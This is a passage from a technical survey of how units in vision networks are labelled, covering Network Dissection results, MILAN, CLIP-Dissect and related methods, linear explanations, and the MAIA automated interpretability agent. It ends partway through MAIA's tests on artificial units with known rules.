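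Bau and colleagues hypothesised that units come to represent the concepts a network needs for its task. One of their examples is the colourisation network, which had almost no colour detectors. However, this network receives only grey images, so its units would have no colour to respond to whatever the task required. Colourisation is also an odd example of a task that does not need colour concepts, since it consists of predicting colours.

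The sound network fits the hypothesis better. Recognising people and cars could help to predict sounds, and the network's detectors include two for cars, two for heads and one for hair. No unit counts as a detector for "person" itself, because the best ones reached an IoU of only 0.03, below the cut-off. But nine other units match the texture "banded", and it isn't obvious how detecting stripes would help to predict sounds.

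Bau and colleagues suggest that recognising textures might be enough for the colourisation and tracking networks. Such explanations are weak because they came after the results. If the tracking network had been full of object detectors, one could have said that tracking requires recognising objects. Hardesty reports that scene detectors made up a larger share of the units in the tracking network than in a network trained to recognise scenes, which would have been hard to predict from the tasks. One of the camera-movement networks has two units that match "ball pit", one with an IoU of 0.09, which is high for this method. Estimating how a camera moves surely doesn't require recognising ball pits. The units probably respond to some colourful or cluttered pattern for which the catalogue has no better name.

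Some evidence for the hypothesis also depends on which units count as detectors. Bau and colleagues mention head detectors in the colourisation network. But in the talk *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations*, by Zhou, Bau and colleagues, the head unit shown has an IoU of 0.038 and the tree unit beside it has 0.039, both just under the threshold Bau and colleagues use for detectors.

Differences between networks may also come from their training images rather than their tasks. ImageNet's 1,000 categories include more than 100 dog breeds, which is enough to explain why a network trained on it would have many dog detectors, even though object recognition in general doesn't require them. Bau and colleagues also found more unique detectors after training on Places365 than on Places205, although both tasks are scene recognition and Places365 has fewer photographs. Its additional categories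 may encourage finer distinctions.

What a network has to predict also affects its units. The colourisation network was trained on ImageNet photographs without labels, and it had far fewer object detectors than the AlexNet trained on the same collection with labels. In supervised classification, the effect of the task is hard to separate from that of the dataset, because the list of categories is part of both.

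Broden's vocabulary also affects the comparison. An ImageNet network could have one unit for poodles and another for terriers, but Network Dissection would label both "dog" and count one unique detector. Broden has 468 scene concepts and takes many of its objects from annotated scenes, so its labels may suit scene-trained networks better. The finding that textures dominate self-supervised networks is also uncertain. Human raters rejected most of the automatic texture labels in the fifth layer of a scene-trained AlexNet, and nobody ran the same check on the self-supervised networks.

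Bau and colleagues tested whether networks with more unique object detectors have more useful features by training a linear classifier on the last convolutional layer of each network to recognise 40 human actions. Networks with more of these detectors tended to give higher accuracy. But the supervised and self-supervised networks formed two separate clusters, so the correlation may mostly reflect the difference between those two groups. The object-trained ResNet-152 gave the highest accuracy, even though the scene-trained version had more unique object detectors. None of these comparisons used ablation, so they can't show that a task requires a particular unit.

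### How labels change in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning, or continuing to train a network on a new task, gives better evidence that training shapes individual units because researchers can compare the same unit before and after. Zhou, Bau and colleagues fine-tuned an object-trained AlexNet on Places365 and a scene-trained one on ImageNet. In the fifth convolutional layer, 139 of 256 units (54%) kept their concept after fine-tuning from objects to scenes, and 135 (53%) did after fine-tuning from scenes to objects.

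Many of the changes suited the new data. In the network retrained on scenes, two dog detectors came to detect horses and cows, which appear in Places categories such as pasture and corral. In the network retrained on objects, several units became dog detectors. Other changes made sense only visually. One unit changed from detecting white dogs to detecting waterfalls, and was labeled "white" and "crystalline" in between.

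The researchers sorted the 117 units whose concepts changed after fine-tuning on scenes by what the old and new concepts had in common. They judged that the two concepts shared a similar shape in 47 units, a similar texture in 31, similar colours in 18 and a similar type of object in 13, while 8 units showed no clear pattern. This suggests that fine-tuning often reuses an existing visual pattern instead of learning a new one. It would also help explain why the fine-tuned networks learned faster than networks trained from scratch and reached almost the same accuracy.

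The figures for kept concepts cover all 256 units, but an AlexNet of this kind has only roughly 100 units above the detector threshold, so many of the units counted must have had a weak best label. A small change in such a unit could alter its label, and a unit could also keep a label that never described it well. Fine-tuning between these datasets also changes both the task and the images, so it can't separate their effects.

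### Training time, dropout and batch normalisation

Bau and colleagues trained variants of one scene-recognising AlexNet to measure the effect of training conditions. Three copies with different random starting weights had similar numbers of detectors, so the larger differences between variants are probably not due to chance.

During training, the variety of concepts grew much more than the number of detectors. After about 12,000 training steps, the network had 88 detectors covering only 29 concepts, according to MIT CSAIL, and ten of the units matched grass. After 1.2 million steps, it had 102 detectors covering 64 concepts. Object and part detectors first appeared at around 10,000 steps, roughly one pass through the training images. Some units changed concept, including two that matched roads before they matched cars and airplanes.

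Dropout is a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units at each step. Without it, the network had more texture detectors and fewer object detectors, and its accuracy was 49.2% instead of 50.0%. Batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's values across a batch of images, raised accuracy to 50.5% but considerably reduced the number of detectors. Bau and colleagues suspect that batch normalisation lets a network rotate its axes more easily during training, so that concepts no longer line up with single units.

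This is only a guess, and the result may be particular to AlexNet. ResNet-152 and DenseNet-161 use batch normalisation throughout, yet they had the highest numbers of unique detectors. Either batch normalisation does less harm in those architectures or their other features outweigh the harm.

### Repeats on vision transformers

No recent study seems to have repeated the whole comparison on modern networks, but several cover parts of it. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) applied Network Dissection to several networks, including the transformer ViT-B/16. The labels varied a lot between architectures and were most diverse for ConvNeXt.

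*From Colors to Classes* (Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues, 2025) is the closest modern repeat, but it uses a different labelling method, CLIP-Dissect, which chooses words from a list using a model that matches images with text. It compares four transformers that each have 12 blocks with 768 outputs per block but were trained differently. One was trained on ImageNet labels and another, CLIP, on pictures with captions. DINOv2 was trained without labels to represent different views of an image consistently, and MAE was trained to fill in missing parts of images.

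In the first block, colours were the main category in every model. For example, 19 variables in the supervised model had the label "green". Textures peaked in the early and middle blocks, and objects, animals and plants took over in the late ones. A ResNet-50 followed much the same order. The effects of training appeared mainly in later blocks:

- CLIP had about a quarter of its labelled variables on activities such as golf or cooking, perhaps because captions often mention what people are doing.
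- MAE had almost half on textures and materials in its middle blocks, and the fewest different concepts overall.
- DINOv2 had a very high share on animals, plants and other natural things in its late blocks, and a steep rise in objects in the last one.

The 2017 finding that self-supervised networks mostly detect textures no longer holds in general. It fits MAE, whose task resembles the earlier one of filling in a missing region, but not DINOv2. However, Dorszewski and colleagues kept only labels that scored above the average for their layer, which weakens the comparison because it leaves a similar number of labels in every model by design. With a fixed threshold, DINOv2 would have shown more concepts than the other models. They also labelled the outputs of each feed-forward layer rather than the units inside it. Those outputs don't pass through an activation function, which makes them weaker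 candidates for labels.

Dorszewski and colleagues also fine-tuned three of the transformers to recognise 200 bird species or eight types of blood cell. Fine-tuning generally reduced the number of different concepts, and for blood cells the labels shifted towards colours and textures. For birds, the labels in CLIP's last blocks shifted strongly towards natural things while DINOv2's hardly changed, yet DINOv2 was more accurate (87% against 80%). A network may need few new units if its existing ones already suit the task.

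The four transformers were trained on different images, so it is still difficult to separate the effect of the task from that of the dataset. In *The Signs Were Always There*, Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026) describe DINOv2 and a supervised transformer as differing only in training objective, but DINOv2 was trained on 142 million images and the supervised model on ImageNet. Using only the signs of individual variables, they could detect 9 of 12 broad ImageNet categories in DINOv2 and 11 in the supervised model.

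Comparing MAE with the original DINO better isolates the effect of the training task, since the standard versions of both learned from unlabelled ImageNet photographs. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2025) fine-tuned both on bird photographs and measured how similar the concepts in their layers were. The average similarity was 0.80 between DINO and MAE, and 0.89 between two DINO runs fine-tuned with different random seeds. This suggests that the original training task still affects a network's concepts after fine-tuning. However, both DINO runs started from the same pretrained network, and two networks trained from scratch on the same task might be less alike.

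*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) examined connections between concepts in three ViT-B/16 models. DINO's connections were strongest in the shallow and middle layers and involved mostly colours and textures, while CLIP relied more on high-level concepts in deep layers. DINO's emphasis resembles that of the self-supervised AlexNets, though the AlexNet results count units that match concepts, not connections between concepts.

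Newer networks may differ partly in concepts that catalogues like Broden leave out. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) searched for dictionary features active in only one of several models. Those found only in DINOv2 included cues to depth, perspective and camera tilt, which fit its training on different views of the same image. Broden has no labels for these, so Network Dissection could not have identified them even if single units had encoded them.

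## MILAN and CLIP-Dissect: describing units without a fixed list of labelled concepts

Adding a concept to Network Dissection's catalogue is slow because people have to outline it in many photographs. For some things that units respond to, such as camera tilt, it isn't clear what to outline. In their 2020 study, Bau, Zhu and colleagues used a segmentation model to draw the outlines, but training such a model also takes hand-made masks, and it can outline only the concepts in them. Two methods from 2022 need no masks for the concepts they name. MILAN uses a trained network to write a phrase about the image regions that activate a unit most. CLIP-Dissect uses CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, to pick a word from a list as long as the user likes.

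### Learning to describe what activates a unit

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2022) starts from a unit's strongest responses, as the earlier methods did. For each unit, a program collects the 15 images that activate it most and marks the regions where the unit's activation is above its 99th percentile. These regions are the unit's exemplar set, E.

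MILAN has to learn how people would describe such a set. Ordinary caption collections were of little use because each caption covers a single image and usually describes the whole scene. Hernandez and colleagues therefore showed Amazon Mechanical Turk workers the exemplar sets of about 20,000 units and asked what the regions had in common. Three people described each unit, which gave about 60,000 descriptions. The units came from seven networks. Six were versions of AlexNet, ResNet-152 and the image generator BigGAN, each trained once on ImageNet and once on Places365. The seventh was DINO, a transformer trained without labels, from which they took 100 feed-forward units in each of the 12 blocks. MILAN still depends on hand labelling, but people do it once and the trained system can then describe units in other networks.

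The researchers trained two models on these descriptions. A captioning network, adapted to take a set of regions instead of one picture, estimates p(d | E), the probability that a person would write description d for the regions in E. A language model that receives only text estimates p(d), the probability that a person would write d about any unit. MILAN looks for the description with the highest pointwise mutual information:

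pmi(d; E) = log p(d | E) − log p(d)

This is the logarithm of p(d | E) / p(d), so it measures how much more likely the description is for this unit than for units in general.

The second term is needed because people often write descriptions that are true but vague. For one unit in AlexNet's third convolutional layer, a worker wrote "text", although the unit responds specifically to text on screens. Suppose the captioning network gives "text" a probability of 0.10 for this unit and "text on screens" only 0.06. Without the penalty, the chosen description would be "text". But people write "text" about many units, say with a probability of 0.02, and rarely write "text on screens", say with a probability of 0.0001. Dividing each phrase's probability for this unit by its general probability gives 5 for "text" and 600 for "text on screens", so the more specific phrase is chosen.

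The full penalty also lowers the scores of common words such as "the", which tends to produce broken sentences. Hernandez and colleagues therefore multiply log p(d) by 0.2. In the invented example, the scores become −1.52 for "text" and −0.97 for "text on screens", so the order stays the same. The search takes 50 likely phrases from the captioning network and ranks them by this score, so it can't find a good description that the captioning network doesn't propose.

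Free-form phrases can describe features that a list of objects and textures cannot. For example, one unit in a scene classifier activates on grass near animals but not on grass alone, and MILAN describes another as responding to the top boundaries of horizontal objects.

### Agreement with people, and transfer to new networks

To test MILAN, Hernandez and colleagues left one network out of the training data, had MILAN describe that network's units, and compared its descriptions with ones people had written. They used BERTScore, which rates how similar two texts are in meaning.

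| Network left out | Logical formulas | Network Dissection | Captioning without the penalty | MILAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| AlexNet, Places365 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| ResNet-152, Places365 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

MILAN scored highest on all four networks, and the penalty helped on each, though barely on the last. MILAN's lead over the older methods probably overstates the difference in quality. It learned from the same kind of phrase that the test uses as reference answers, while Network Dissection returns one word and Mu and Andreas's method returns a formula. A formula can be a fair description of a unit and still score poorly because it is worded so differently from what a person would write.

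The researchers also tested MILAN on kinds of networks that were absent from its training. When trained only on convolutional units, it scored 0.34 on units from the DINO transformer. When trained only on classifiers, it scored 0.34 on BigGAN, which generates images. When trained on BigGAN and tested on classifiers, it scored 0.27, the lowest result in the study. Scores ranged from 0.28 to 0.52 when the training and test units came from the same networks. MILAN can therefore describe units from networks whose task was absent from its training, which is necessary for comparisons across tasks. However, the experiment covered only two tasks, classifying images and generating them.

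Some of MILAN's errors are serious. It described brass instruments as noodle dishes, defaulted to "similar color patterns" for unfamiliar things, and sometimes described the surroundings instead of the marked region. It also left out cupcakes when describing a unit that responds to both dog faces and cupcakes. Hernandez and colleagues call these comparisons a sanity check and argue that the real test is whether the descriptions help people do something with a network.

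### Auditing and editing a network

The MILAN paper tested three uses for the descriptions. The first was to describe every unit in a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, then remove units in an order based on the wording of their descriptions. Removing units whose descriptions had many adjectives or prepositions lowered accuracy faster than removing units at random. Removing units whose descriptions combined very different words, such as dogs and cupcakes, did less damage than random removal. The wording of a description therefore gave some information about a unit's importance, even though MILAN's descriptions are based only on what activates the unit.

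The second use was an audit of 12 networks that another research group had trained on ImageNet after blurring the faces to protect the people in it. Hernandez and colleagues used MILAN to search these networks, and their counterparts trained on the ordinary images, for units described with words such as "face" or "nose", then checked the matches by hand. They found 213 face units in the ordinary networks and 142 in the networks trained on blurred faces. Blurring had reduced the number by a third, but many units still responded to clear faces, and a few seemed to respond more strongly to the faces of women or of Asian people. The hand check removed false alarms but could not recover face units that MILAN had described in other words, so both counts may be too low.

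The third experiment used MILAN's descriptions to repair a network. The researchers trained a ResNet-18 on ten ImageNet classes and printed the correct class name in the corner of half the training images. The network was 58.8% accurate on test images with a random class name in the corner, compared with 69.9% on images without the text. MILAN's descriptions mentioned text, words or letters for 300 of the 1,024 units examined. The researchers ranked these 300 by how much the network depended on them for ordinary validation images, then removed them one by one, starting with the least important.

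Removing 13 units raised accuracy on pictures with misleading text by 4.9 percentage points. Removing units chosen by the same ranking, but without regard to their descriptions, raised it by less than one point, so the descriptions accounted for most of the gain. The gain fell from 4.9 to 3.1 points when no misleading pictures were used to decide when to stop removing units. In both cases, the text still reduced the network's accuracy, perhaps because sensitivity to it was spread over hundreds of units.

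### Picking a word with CLIP

MILAN's vocabulary and style come from its 60,000 training descriptions, and extending it to very different images would require collecting more. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) avoids collecting descriptions by using CLIP, an existing model trained on captioned pictures. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which turns its input into a list of numbers. Training made the two lists similar when a picture and a text belong together.

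CLIP-Dissect needs a set of probe images, which can be any pictures, and a list of words. Oikarinen and Weng usually use the 20,000 most common English words. The program first computes a matrix P with one row per image and one column per word, where each entry is CLIP's similarity score for that image and word. It then runs the same images through the network under study. For a convolutional unit, it averages each image's activation map into a single number, so each unit has a list with one activation per image. Finally, it finds the word whose column in P best fits the unit's list.

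The accuracy of the labels depends heavily on how this fit is measured. Oikarinen and Weng tried four similarity functions on the output units of a ResNet-50, whose correct labels are the names of ImageNet's classes. Cosine similarity, which compares the two lists directly, found the right name for 10% of the units on average over four sets of probe images. Oikarinen and Weng suspect that it gives too much weight to the many images on which a unit is barely active. The function they recommend, SoftWPMI, found the right name for 77%. Like MILAN, it rewards a label that fits the unit and penalises one that would fit any unit, but it computes both terms from P, without training.

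The calculation starts by turning each row of P into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(t | x) = exp(10 · P(x, t)) / Σ_s exp(10 · P(x, s))

Here x is an image, t is a word, and s runs over all the words in the list. Next, each image gets a weight w(x), the assumed probability that it shows the unit's concept. The weight is 0.998 for the image that activates the unit most, decreases evenly to 0.97 for the hundredth, and is 0 for all the others. The score of word t for the unit is

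score(t) = Σ_x log[1 − w(x) · (1 − p(t | x))] − log p(t)

An image with a weight of 0 adds log 1, which is 0, so only the top 100 images affect the sum. An image with a weight near 1 adds roughly log p(t | x), which is strongly negative if the word doesn't fit the image. The exponential of the sum measures how well the word fits the unit, and p(t) is the average of this measure over all units in the layer.

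### An example with four images and three words

Take a layer with only two units, A and B, and the words "snow", "dog" and "outdoors". Suppose CLIP gives these similarities:

| Image | Snow | Dog | Outdoors | Activation of A | Activation of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ski slope | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 9 | 0 |
| Snowy forest | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 7 | 1 |
| Dog in a park | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1 | 6 |
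| Dog on a beach | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0 | 8 |

The first formula turns the ski slope's row into probabilities of 0.45, 0.06 and 0.49, and the snowy forest's row into 0.42, 0.07 and 0.51. To keep the arithmetic short, give each unit's top two images a weight of 1 and the other two a weight of 0. The fit between a word and unit A is then just the product of the word's probabilities for the two snowy pictures:

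- snow: 0.45 × 0.42 = 0.189
- dog: 0.06 × 0.07 = 0.004
- outdoors: 0.49 × 0.51 = 0.250

Fit alone would give unit A the label "outdoors". But "outdoors" fits unit B almost as well (0.244), while "snow" barely fits B (0.004). The average fits over both units are 0.096 for "snow", 0.101 for "dog" and 0.247 for "outdoors". Subtracting the logarithm of each average from the logarithm of A's fit gives scores of 0.67 for "snow", −3.18 for "dog" and 0.01 for "outdoors", so A gets the label "snow".

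Because the penalty comes from the other units in the layer, a unit's label depends partly on them. If B also responded to snow, the word "snow" would lose its advantage for A, even though A had not changed.

### Accuracy where the answer is known

Output units are convenient for testing these methods because their correct names are known. Oikarinen and Weng used CLIP-Dissect to name the output units of a ResNet-50, with ImageNet's validation images as probes and the 1,000 class names as the word list, and 95% of the names were correct. They then compared CLIP-Dissect with Network Dissection on a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, using the output units for the 267 of its 365 classes whose names appear in Broden. Both methods used Broden's images and words. CLIP-Dissect named 58% of these units correctly and Network Dissection 44%, even though only Network Dissection used Broden's human-annotated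 masks.

MILAN writes its own phrases, which would rarely match a class name exactly, so the researchers used a separate language model to measure how close each label was in meaning to the true class name. The average similarity was 0.53 for CLIP-Dissect with 20,000 words, 0.30 for Network Dissection and 0.28 for MILAN. CLIP-Dissect's larger vocabulary explains only part of its lead, since it still averaged 0.42 when limited to Broden's words.

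These figures are weaker evidence about hidden units, because training makes an output unit respond to one nameable class, whereas a hidden unit may respond to several things or to nothing that has a name. Oikarinen and Weng had two people judge whether the labels of 500 randomly chosen hidden units matched the ten images that activated each unit most. About 66% of the labels matched, counting each "maybe" as half. Labels matched best in the first layer and worst in the middle layers. In a larger survey, paid raters gave the labels an average of 3.57 out of 5, but they gave randomly chosen words 2.61, so their ratings were rather generous. CLIP-Dissect was more than ten times faster than MILAN.

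CLIP-Dissect returns the best-scoring word even when no word describes the unit well. Oikarinen and Weng suggest ignoring labels with a score of 0.16 or less, which leaves 70% of the units they examined in the ResNet-18 and 78% in the ResNet-50. Some units have nothing to describe because they are dead, meaning that they are practically never active. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024), Oikarinen and Weng report that about 5% of the feed-forward units in the last block of one ViT-B/16 are dead. In a ViT-L/16, every feed-forward unit in the last block was dead, and deleting the block did not change the network's accuracy.

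### What the label owes to CLIP, the word list and the images

CLIP-Dissect works only as well as CLIP does on the images in question. Oikarinen and Weng expect trouble with specialised images, such as astronomical ones, and suggest replacing CLIP with a similar model trained for the field. CLIP also has weaknesses on ordinary photographs. In the first layer of a ResNet-152, CLIP-Dissect labelled one unit "zebra" that probably responds to stripes, and another "underwater" that probably responds to blue. It entirely missed that a third unit responds to white backgrounds. CLIP learned from captions, in which people tend to mention a zebra rather than its stripes.

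CLIP-Dissect can only choose labels from its word list. Shortening the list from 20,000 words to 3,000 lowered the labels' similarity to the true class names from 0.53 to 0.42. But in 2024 work by the same researchers on a related method, a list of about 8,400 selected terms did better than the 20,000 common words, perhaps because it had less noise and more precise names. Even with a long list, many units can get the same label. *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* (2024) applied CLIP-Dissect to a layer of 64 units and got only 22 different labels.

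The probe images matter even more. With the class names as the concept list, accuracy on the ResNet-50's output units was 95% with ImageNet photographs, 71% with Broden's images and 46% with CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories. CIFAR-100 has no pictures of dogs or birds, but CLIP-Dissect still named the right breed for 46 of 118 dog units and the right species for 22 of 59 bird units. It identified the units for two kinds of heron from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs, which apparently resemble herons to both CLIP and the network. Network Dissection cannot do this, because a concept missing from the images has an IoU of 0. However, since CLIP-Dissect can assign a label when none of the probe images show the thing it names, checking such a label requires other pictures.

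### Location and misleading company

Averaging an activation map discards the spatial information that Network Dissection relied on. In a 7 by 7 map, a value of 49 at one location and 0 elsewhere gives the same average as a value of 1 everywhere, although the first pattern suggests a small object and the second a property of the whole scene. CLIP also receives the whole image, so it may match a word to something in a part where the unit isn't active. Oikarinen and Weng name this as the method's main limitation compared with earlier work.

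In *SAND*, Srinivas, Oikarinen and colleagues (2025) restore the location by hiding everything outside the region where the unit is active before CLIP compares the picture with words. Unlike a rectangular crop, the mask can follow an irregular shape. They assess the labels with human raters and generated images, and adapt the method to medical images. *Accuracy Improvement of Neuron Concept Discovery Using CLIP with Grad-CAM-Based Attention Regions* (Sannomiya and Hotta, 2025) also directs CLIP to selected parts of the picture.

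Another solution is to keep Network Dissection's masks but generate them automatically. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, use segmentation models that accept any text as the name of a region, including names absent from their training, and then search for logical formulas as before. This method still compares regions but doesn't need a fixed list of concepts. However, segmentation errors carry over to the labels.

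Masking cannot separate two things that occupy the same region. Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, describe a unit that responds to cartons. Cats like to sit in cartons, so its top images are full of cats, and a method that looks only at those images may well label it "cat". Their solution is to find pictures that resemble the top images but hardly activate the unit. For each top image x⁺, a program finds the most similar image x⁻, as CLIP measures it, on which the unit's activation is below average. With φ for CLIP's list of numbers (scaled to length 1) and ⟨ , ⟩ for the similarity of two such lists, it then removes what the two images share:

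v = φ(x⁺) − γ ⟨φ(x⁺), φ(x⁻)⟩ φ(x⁻)

The setting γ, between 0 and 1, controls how much the subtraction removes. If x⁻ shows a cat without a carton, the subtraction removes most of "cat" and leaves "carton". *Identifying interpretable subspaces in image representations* had earlier used weakly activating images more crudely, to delete unwanted words from a list of candidates.

Bouanani and colleagues generated pictures from each label and measured how strongly the pictures activated the unit, as a share of its highest activation on real images. For 200 units of a ResNet-50, the average was 34% with their labels and 31% with CLIP-Dissect's, a modest improvement. The subtraction can also remove too much. One sparse-autoencoder feature responds to elephants, and the similar pictures that did not activate it showed other animals in the same habitat. Subtracting what the two groups shared removed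 the animal, and the label became "elephant tree", a plant. With γ set to 0.5, the label referred to the elephant again. In a test on skin lesions, where the two groups of pictures looked almost identical to CLIP, full subtraction did worse than plain CLIP-Dissect.

### Looking beyond the top images

MILAN uses 15 images per unit and CLIP-Dissect uses 100, although a unit may be active on thousands. Oikarinen and Weng noticed in their first paper that labels fit the top 0.1% of images well but were often only loosely related to images from the top 1% or 5%. In 2024, they measured how much this matters to the network by setting each unit of a ResNet-50 to zero and recording how the network's accuracy and loss (the error that training minimises) changed on each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. They called the average of the two changes the unit's impact on that image.

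| Images included, from most to least activating | Share of the unit's total impact |
|---|---|
| top 15 | 0.26% |
| top 100 | 1.5% |
| top 10% | 31% |
| top 50% | 77% |

The top 15 images are only 0.03% of the set, so each has nearly nine times the impact of an average image. But there are so few of them that more than 99% of the total impact comes from other images. This is a strong argument against treating a label based on top images as a full account of a unit. One weakness is that the total adds up the size of every change, whether it helps or harms, so tens of thousands of tiny effects can outweigh a few large ones. Some of those tiny effects may be noise that no description should have to cover.

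Their alternative, linear explanations, describes a unit as a weighted sum of concepts and fits it to all the images. The predicted activation for image x is

s(x) = w₁ p(c₁ | x) + w₂ p(c₂ | x) + …

where p(c | x) is the probability that concept c is present. The probabilities come either from the dataset's own labels or from SigLIP, a relative of CLIP that judges each concept separately, so that a picture can contain several at once. A program fits the weights by regression in a way that pushes most of them to zero. It then builds the final explanation one concept at a time, up to ten, and stops when another concept would raise the correlation with the real activations by less than 0.02.

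Unit 136 in the last stage of the ResNet-50, for example, responds most strongly to snowmobiles, skis and sleds, and the earlier methods described only these. The unit also responds less strongly to dogs, and the linear explanation includes both groups.

To compare methods, Oikarinen and Weng used each unit's label to predict its activation on 10,000 images not used for fitting, then correlated the predictions with the real values. For the last stage of the ResNet-50, the average correlation was 0.09 for MILAN, 0.12 for Network Dissection, 0.19 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.38 for linear explanations with SigLIP. Linear explanations had two advantages in this test, though neither accounts for their whole lead. They contained 4.7 concepts on average while the others had one, and the predictions came from another SigLIP model, which may share the first one's mistakes. When a CLIP model made the predictions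 instead, linear explanations scored 0.30 and CLIP-Dissect 0.17. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) limited linear explanations to a single concept and still measured 0.24, against 0.19 for CLIP-Dissect. When they had people judge which images contained each concept, linear explanations again came first and CLIP-Dissect second.

A correlation of 0.38 still leaves most of a unit's behaviour unexplained. Oikarinen and Weng also replaced each unit's real activations with the predicted ones and measured how well this preserved the network's loss, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always using the unit's average. Linear explanations scored 0.07 and the earlier methods about 0.02. Oikarinen and Weng think better concept models would help, but that many units have no short description.

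Like CLIP-Dissect, linear explanations use one value per image, so they don't capture where in the image a unit responds. This matters little in the last stage of a ResNet, where the network averages each map before classifying, but in the first stage the correlation dropped to 0.23. Oikarinen and Weng suggest fitting the same weighted sums to labelled pixels or regions, which would take considerably more computation.

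## MAIA and its successors: labelling units by running experiments

The methods described so far all choose a label from existing images, although some researchers later generated images to score the finished labels. When things usually appear together in existing images, it is hard to tell which of them a unit responds to. For example, a unit whose top images all show boats on water may respond to the boat, the water or the combination. A label chosen from those images records a correlation, and adding more photographs helps only if some show boats out of water or water without boats.

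An experiment can separate features that usually appear together, such as boats and water. An image generator can draw a boat on a trailer in a car park, and an editing program can replace a boat at sea with a rock while leaving the sea unchanged. If the unit is active on the first picture and inactive on the second, both results fit the label "boat" and contradict the label "water". This is causal evidence about what the unit responds to, because the experimenter changed the image and then measured the activation. It doesn't show whether the network uses the unit, which has to be tested by ablation.

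### How MAIA tests a hypothesis

Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, automated such experiments with a system called MAIA. It is an agent, meaning a model that pursues a goal over many steps by writing short programs, running them and using the results to plan the next step. The model was GPT-4V, an early vision-language model from OpenAI. Its programs can run any image through the network under study, which returns the unit's highest activation and a copy of the image with the active region highlighted. They can also call on four main tools:

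- a search for the 15 images in ImageNet's validation set that activate the unit most
- an image generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5, which draws a picture from a text description
- an image editor, InstructPix2Pix, which changes a picture according to a written instruction
- a second copy of GPT-4V, which describes the highlighted regions without knowing the current hypotheses

MAIA often begins with the 15 images that most strongly activate a unit. The researchers instruct it to then list several hypotheses, some general and some very specific. If the images showed people in bow ties, for example, the unit might respond to bow ties, to formal clothes or to anything worn at the neck.

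MAIA next generates pictures to distinguish between the hypotheses. For this unit, it tested a bow tie on a pet and a bow tie on a child. High activation on both would count against the hypotheses that the unit detects formal dress or a particular kind of wearer. An edit, such as replacing the bow tie with a plain shirt, can then test whether the bow tie is necessary. If the activation drops while the wearer and background stay the same, the bow tie was responsible. Editing can also produce combinations that no photograph contains, such as the horse with antelope horns that MAIA made in another run.

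After each experiment, MAIA logs the images and activations, revises its list of hypotheses and writes the next program. It is supposed to continue until it has proved or disproved every hypothesis. It then returns a longer description and a short label, joining the concepts with "OR" if the unit responds to several. The project's web page, MIT CSAIL's *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (2024), has excerpts from other runs, including one that used generated pictures to test a unit for tennis balls.

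MAIA is instructed to update its hypotheses only when an image produces a higher activation than earlier ones did. This seems to work against the purpose of the experiments, because a hypothesis is refuted when an image that should activate the unit fails to do so. The rule may encourage MAIA to search for the single most activating image, a mistake it does sometimes make.

### Results on real units

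Rott Shaham and colleagues ran MAIA on 100 units from each of three networks: a ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet labels, the DINO transformer and CLIP's ResNet-50 image encoder. They compared its labels with MILAN's and with those of eight interpretability researchers, who labelled a quarter of the units using the same tools as MAIA. The researchers needed a median of seven rounds of experiments per unit, and up to 39 for difficult ones.

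The main test measured how well a label predicts activations on new images. For each of a unit's three labels, GPT-4 wrote seven descriptions of pictures that should activate the unit and seven of unrelated pictures. Another copy of GPT-4 then picked from all 42 descriptions the seven that fitted each label best and the seven that fitted it worst. An image generator produced the pictures, and the researchers recorded the unit's average activation on each group. Pooling the descriptions penalises incomplete labels. If a unit responds to trains and dogs but its label mentions only trains, pictures of dogs may end up in the unrelated group and activate the unit strongly.

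In a second test, people read a description and chose which of four sets of real photographs from ImageNet activated the unit strongly, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The table shows results from both tests. The activations come from the first version of Rott Shaham and colleagues' study. Activations are comparable only within a row, because each network has its own scale.

| Network | Activation on matching pictures: MILAN | MAIA | Experts | Correct choices by people: MILAN | MAIA | Experts |
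|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 2.99 | 3.50 | 4.15 | 66% | 79% | 85% |
| DINO | 1.03 | 1.93 | 1.97 | 48% | 67% | 81% |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 2.79 | 3.41 | 3.29 | 57% | 65% | 70% |

MAIA did better than MILAN on every network in both tests. In the test with generated pictures, it matched the experts on two of the three networks, and Rott Shaham and colleagues describe it as often on par with them. In the test with photographs, the experts' descriptions were more useful than MAIA's for all three networks, and much more useful for DINO. Labels that seem equally good on generated pictures can therefore differ in how well they help people predict a unit's response to photographs.

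MAIA's lead over MILAN also comes almost entirely from late layers. In the last stage of the ResNet-152, the average activation was 7.10 with MAIA's labels and 5.41 with MILAN's. In the four earlier parts of the network, the two methods differed by at most 0.05. The colours, edges and textures typical of early units are harder to request from an image generator than objects are.

### Units with known rules

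Nobody knows the correct label of a hidden unit, so the researchers also built 85 artificial units with known labels. Each combines a model that finds objects from a text description with another that outlines them. The first model's confidence serves as the activation and the outline as the active region, so MAIA can study an artificial unit the same way as a real one. Some units respond to a single concept, such as stripes, some to either of two concepts, such as a train or an instrument, and some to one concept only when another is present, such as a dog with a leash.

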